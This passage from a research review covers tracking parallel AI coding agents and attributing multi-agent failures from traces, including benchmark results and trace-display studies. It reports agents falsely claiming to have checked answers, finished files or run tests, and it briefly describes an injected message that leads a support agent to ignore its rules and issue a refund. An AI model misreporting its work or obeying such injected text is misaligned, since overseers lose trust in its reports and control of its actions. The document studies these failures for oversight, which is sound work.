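- Helpers that a session starts for itself have no rows of their own. One row can therefore stand for several agents, which makes merging easy.

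A programmer can also ask for a session by description. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, users of some versions of the company's coding app can ask it to find a related session or continue an existing one. They don't have to remember the session's name, but the app could pick the wrong one when two sessions involve similar work.

### Separate copies of the code

Names identify the sessions but not the changes they make. If two agents work in the same folder, the list of changed files mixes their edits, and the programmer has to work out which agent made each one. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an agent does not notice when another has changed a file it is working on.

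The usual way to keep agents' work separate is to give each session its own worktree, a feature of the version-control program Git. Each worktree has its own working copy of the files and its own branch (a separate line of changes), but all worktrees share one history. Programmers use them mainly to stop agents from overwriting each other's work. Worktrees also help programmers tell which agent made a change, because any work in a folder that hasn't yet been committed to Git comes from the one session assigned to that folder.

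In *Maximize Git Efficiency with Parallel Agents and Worktrees*, Adron (2026) reports losing edits when two agents shared a folder. The solution was a set of scripts that create a folder and a branch for each task and name both after it. A task called "add-list-webhooks" gets the folder ".trees/add-list-webhooks" and the branch "agent/add-list-webhooks". When a session's window, folder and branch are all named after its task, the programmer doesn't have to remember which ones belong together. If the names are unrelated, there are 3! × 3! = 36 ways to match the windows, folders and branches of three sessions, and only one is right.

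Shared files can also lead a programmer to blame the wrong agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that tested how a program handled different file formats, one testing Markdown and the other JSON. The Markdown agent created a file of test data. The JSON agent then replaced it, and the Markdown agent carried on with the wrong data. A programmer who saw only the Markdown agent's results might start correcting that agent, although the JSON agent had caused the problem.

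Separate folders would have prevented that mix-up but not another one in the same work. One agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while the agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". They had separate files, but nobody had given them a complete description of how the parts should fit together, so the failed test alone was not a reason to blame either agent.

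Claude Code now moves most new background sessions into their own worktrees before they edit anything. But a session that the programmer already had open keeps editing in the same directory when she sends it to the background, and sessions outside a Git project share the folder unless she isolates them another way. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that members of an "agent team", a group of sessions that message each other, don't get separate worktrees, so someone has to divide the files among them.

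Some developers avoid this separation. Long and colleagues interviewed one who kept to a single branch because "multiple branches gets too confusing too quickly". *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) quotes a programmer who runs three to eight agents in a grid of terminals. He tried worktrees but went back to keeping most of his agents in one folder. Worktrees make it clearer which agent changed a file, but they give the programmer more places to keep track of. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how well the names match.

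### Letting one session coordinate the others

A programmer can also hand the tracking to another agent. Groth now has one coordinating session for each product or area of work, such as customer support. The coordinator writes no code. It starts a session for each job, follows up on it and brings him any questions, so he seldom has to check a dozen conversations. A higher-level coordinator sends him a summary every morning.

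Groth reports 5,001 commits (saved sets of changes) across his company's projects in the two weeks after he settled on this system. One of his products received 2,028 of them, more than in the previous five years. These numbers are little evidence about confusion, and they exaggerate the change in output, because he used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. He also switched AI models at about the same time, and he credits the new model with much of the improvement. With the earlier model, he still opened individual sessions "a lot".

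Designers of chat assistants face the same choice between one voice and several, but programmers usually keep access to the agents underneath. In agent teams, the lead session assigns the work and combines the results, but the user can also talk to any member directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. If she changes the plan this way, she may need to tell the lead too, or it could keep working from the old one.

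The accuracy of a coordinator's summary depends on the reports it receives. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an overview that requires evidence from agents. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it writes a short "receipt" that names the project, the item on the project's checklist, the result and the files that support it. The software rejects the receipt if the item isn't on the checklist, if the files lie outside the project or if they have changed since. In one example, an agent has completed 23 of 30 test runs, up from 17. The runs count for 30% of the project, so the progress bar moves up by 6/30 × 30 = 6 percentage points.

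These checks should catch a result filed under the wrong project. They are less useful for telling apart two agents on the same project, because a file can be in the right place and unchanged whichever agent produced it. About 30 members of the researchers' lab use the overview, and one workspace holds 36 projects. Ye and colleagues have not yet compared the overview with anything else. They plan to test how well people find blocked projects and choose what to work on next. Those tests would not show whether people credit work to the right agent.

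*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display that hides the agents until something goes wrong. The user describes what she wants, and a coordinating agent turns this into goals and assigns them to specialised agents. The display normally shows only progress towards each goal. In Zhou's example, a trip to San Francisco, the outbound flight conflicts with an evening show. The display marks both goals, and the user can open a panel that shows the agents involved and suggests fixes. Only the affected work pauses while she decides.

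OrchVis has not been evaluated, and Zhou leaves user studies to future work. Its approach would suit a user who needs to know about particular agents only when their work clashes. But identifying the two agents in a conflict doesn't show which of them, if either, made a mistake. The flight agent may have ignored the show, the agent planning the evening may have ignored the flight, or the coordinator may not have told either agent about the other's plans. If nobody had listed the number of hotel guests as a requirement, OrchVis could also miss a booking for the wrong number, since that error causes no conflict, and the agent responsible would stay hidden.

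## Finding out afterwards which agent did what

A supervisor often learns that something went wrong only after the agents have finished. She can then open the trace, which usually records which agent took each step, so she doesn't have to remember who did what. But she still has to work out which agent caused the failure, and the trace may contain agents' false claims about their own work.

### A wrong answer in four steps

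*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents looks for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program finds the right answer, Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misreads it as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. For illustration, the version below adds the agents' names, the first step and the claim about checking.

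| Step | Agent | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the two birthplaces that are farthest apart |
| 2 | Coder | Runs a program, which prints "Braintree, Honolulu" |
| 3 | Analyst | Writes that the answer is Honolulu and Quincy |
| 4 | Reporter | Gives the user "Honolulu, Quincy" and claims to have checked it against the program's output |

Who performed each step is a matter of record. The reporter delivered the wrong answer, and the analyst had written it one step earlier.

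Deciding which agent introduced the error requires a causal judgement. The supervisor has to compare steps 2 and 3, notice that Braintree has become Quincy, and check that the program was right. The reporter only passed the mistake on, so it would be wrong to blame the reporter alone.

She also has to decide whether the reporter's account of its work is true. The trace contains no step in which the reporter opened the program's output, so if the trace is complete, the reporter's claim to have checked is false.

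*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting either the analyst's error at step 3 or the reporter's at step 4 would have saved the answer, so the analyst is responsible only because step 3 came first. The rule makes sense for finding where a mistake began, but if the reporter's job was to check the analyst's work, the supervisor should probably fix both.

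A single agent's trace can mislead in the same way. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, then issues the refund, so the refund step only carries out the earlier decision. Its method for finding the cause is to change a step and check whether the outcome changes, rather than ask a language model to judge the transcript.

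### Naming the responsible agent automatically

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that one agent's invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through later exchanges until its origin is hard to find. Searching by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures for a benchmark called Who&When, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Some investigations are far larger. For one published in August 2026, the evaluation group METR had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents had done.

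Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could do the experts' job of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best method for identifying the agent was to have the model read the whole trace at once, which gave the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 8.7%. The best method for finding the step was to have it read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, which gave the right step in 14.2% of failures but the right agent in only 32%. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so even the best result for steps was barely better than chance.

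Later methods do much better. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduced ECHO, which gives several copies of a model different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to focus on details, and has them vote. *CockpitHAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a panel, but shows each analyst the most detail about steps that depend on one another, even if they are far apart in the trace. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two parts of Who&When. One part has traces of up to 130 steps from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The other has traces of at most 10 steps from teams assembled by an algorithm.

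| Method and model | Agent, hand-built | Agent, algorithm | Step, hand-built | Step, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0 | 29.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole trace at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.4 | 51.1 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| ECHO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 67.9 | 67.2 | 26.8 | 27.2 |
| Whole trace at once, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (2026) | 65.3 | 67.2 | 21.7 | 32.8 |
| CockpitHAT, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (2026) | 77.9 | 86.5 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
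| Whole trace at once, Jev (2026) | 50.0 | 64.3 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
| BLADE, Jev (2026) | 58.6 | 66.7 | 31.0 | 54.0 |

The two 2026 papers used different models and settings, so the table can't show whether CockpitHAT or BLADE is the better method. It suggests that much of the progress in finding steps came from better models. When GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, it found the right step in 3.5% of the hand-built team's failures. Both newer models, reading the trace the same way, found it in more than 20%.

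Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a marked gap between the two for every method it compares. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is partly because an agent may act many times in a trace. A method can therefore name the right agent but pick the wrong action. Knowing the agent may be enough for a supervisor who wants to replace it, but not for one who wants to know what to change in its instructions.

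### How BLADE reaches a verdict

BLADE uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the birthplace trace, it would work roughly like this:

1. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, if any. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3. Step 3 should depend on step 2, and step 4 on step 3.
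2. BLADE selects up to two likely sources for each step, and Jev judges how the step used each one. It should find that step 3 misinterpreted step 2, and that step 4 passed on an error that already existed.
3. Jev reads the whole trace again along with these findings and picks the step most likely to be decisive. It can still choose any step, because an early mistake may have been harmless or another agent may have corrected it.
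4. BLADE looks up which agent the trace records for that step, and names it as responsible.

The agent's name in the verdict therefore comes from the record, but the choice of step is an inference. If Jev picks step 4 by mistake, BLADE will correctly name the reporter as the agent that wrote step 4 but wrongly hold that agent responsible.

Judging how each step used its sources improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over knowing only the links. The whole process costs an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 failures that Guo and colleagues tested.

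Most of those failures came from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the cause much more certain than an expert's opinion does, but inserted errors seem easier to find. Guo and colleagues found the decisive step in 80.9% of Magentic-One's failures when the error was inserted, and in 31.0% when it arose naturally.

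Trace length probably explains part of this difference. Among the runs with inserted errors, BLADE's step accuracy was 78.8% for those with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones. The experts may also have mislabelled some of the natural failures. Still, supervisors have to deal with natural failures and long traces, so the lower figure is a better guide to what they can expect.

### Returning a range of steps

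*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a range of steps, rather than a single step, that contains the decisive error with a stated probability. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the width of the range from past cases.

Suppose a supervisor has nine old failures in which experts have marked the decisive step, and she wants a range of steps that will contain the decisive step of a new failure 80% of the time. A language model gives every step a suspicion score. For each old failure, she adds up the scores from the start of the trace to the marked step and divides by the trace's length. She then sorts the nine results and takes the eighth smallest as her threshold. If a new failure is like the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has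 an 80% chance of being at or below the threshold.

Say the threshold is 0.30, and a new trace has five steps with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The running totals, divided by five, are

0.04, 0.12, 0.28, 0.40, 0.44.

The first three steps are within the threshold, so the supervisor reads them and skips the last two. Other versions of the method cut steps from the start or from both ends.

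The guarantee holds even if the suspicion scores are poor, but poor scores make the range wide. On Who&When, with a target of keeping the decisive step 80% of the time, the best version removed 31% of the trace on average. A supervisor with a 50-step trace would still have about 35 steps to read. Deleting a random 20% of the steps would also meet the target, so the gain over chance is small. Some of that gain probably comes from position, since the decisive errors in Who&When tend to occur early and this version cuts from the end.

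The 80% is also an average over many failures, and the chance for a particular failure can be very different. It depends on new failures resembling the old ones and on each having a single decisive error. If the experts marked the wrong steps in the old failures, the range will reliably contain the kind of step they marked, which may not be the cause. A range of 35 steps will usually include the work of several agents, so it narrows the search but doesn't show which agent was at fault.

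Feng and colleagues mainly want to use these ranges to restart a failed team from a point before its mistake, which doesn't require deciding which agent was at fault. In tests on maths problems, restarting from the beginning of the range solved 68% to 77% of the tasks, depending on where the errors tended to occur. Restarting from the single most suspicious step solved 67% to 76%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

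### Labels that separate record from inference

If a display labeled each wrong answer with the agent responsible, such as "Error caused by: analyst", then at BLADE's accuracy one in three labels would name the wrong agent on the algorithm-built teams, and about two in five would on the hand-built team. The supervisor couldn't tell from the labels which ones were wrong. In the drone experiment, people often accepted a mistaken report even with the video in front of them, so many would probably accept a mistaken label too.

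The smaller findings behind a verdict are even less suitable as labels. Steps where BLADE found that an agent had misused a source were decisive 59.5% of the time on the runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9% of the time on Who&When's natural failures. On natural failures, a display that marked every such step in red would mostly highlight steps that didn't cause the failure.

A safer label would separate what was recorded from what was inferred. Beside the wrong birthplaces, it could show "Written by: reporter" as recorded and "Error probably introduced by: analyst, step 3" as inferred, with the program's output and the analyst's sentence underneath. The supervisor could then see that Braintree had been changed to Quincy. None of these studies tested such a label. The recorded part can also be wrong, for example if two agents use the same account, but better logging can fix that.

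Inferred labels are more useful when counted across many failures. Zhang and colleagues counted verdicts across all of Magentic-One's failures, and every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that had caused the most. A supervisor could use such a count to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. But the count covered only one team, and a method that tends to name a particular agent would produce a misleading total.

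### People reading traces

The supervisor can also read the trace herself, and researchers have tried to make that easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study in which 12 people each ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, an assistant that browses the web. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result. In six attempts at a task comparing aquarium prices, the assistant couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed. The researchers don't report whether anyone confused one run with another.

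They then built a display that lists the assistant's assumptions and the task's requirements, marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and links it to the evidence in the trace. Another 12 people judged whether finished answers were correct, using this display for half the answers and the ordinary trace for the rest. Each answer came from one run of one assistant, so this study did not test whether people could tell agents apart.

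| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to judge, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. We can calculate from the published averages that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

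Those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was correct. The check marks may be part of the reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made them by hand from the assistant's account, so if the assistant wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display did improve accuracy. The display shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, and users can open a desk to see a timeline, files and commands. Eight people answered questions about one agent's trace in AgentGUI and another's in a standard dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, and the average time per question was 90 seconds with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Part of the gain in accuracy came from one score of 50% with the dashboard. AgentGUI can show many agents, but people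 studied one agent's trace at a time, so they did not have to work out which agent had done something.

The two studies probably differ because they asked people for different things. Zhao and colleagues asked about facts in the trace, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time, and told people where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the answer was right, which people couldn't look up. If so, a better display should help a supervisor more with finding out which agent wrote a sentence than with deciding which agent introduced a mistake.

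### When an agent's own account is wrong

One person who ordered a pizza through Magentic-UI also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for complaints of this kind in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to do a job as the user expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. In one case, an agent claimed to have finished work on 15 files but had not updated one of them.

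That 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. People post about failures they notice and find annoying, and they may not notice a convincing false report. In a separate survey, Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users each rate five of the 23 kinds of failure. How often users said they had experienced each kind was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. They rated misreported actions as relatively serious and hard to notice.

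When there are several agents, a false report from one can also lead the supervisor to blame another. Suppose a testing agent claims to have run all the tests but skipped half of them, and the program later crashes. A supervisor who believes the claim may conclude that the coding agent broke something after the tests. She can check which tests ran by opening the full record of commands in a run logger such as ParallelPilot's, but a summary may just repeat the testing agent's claim.

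One of the surveyed users had learned to look through the changed lines of code before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.
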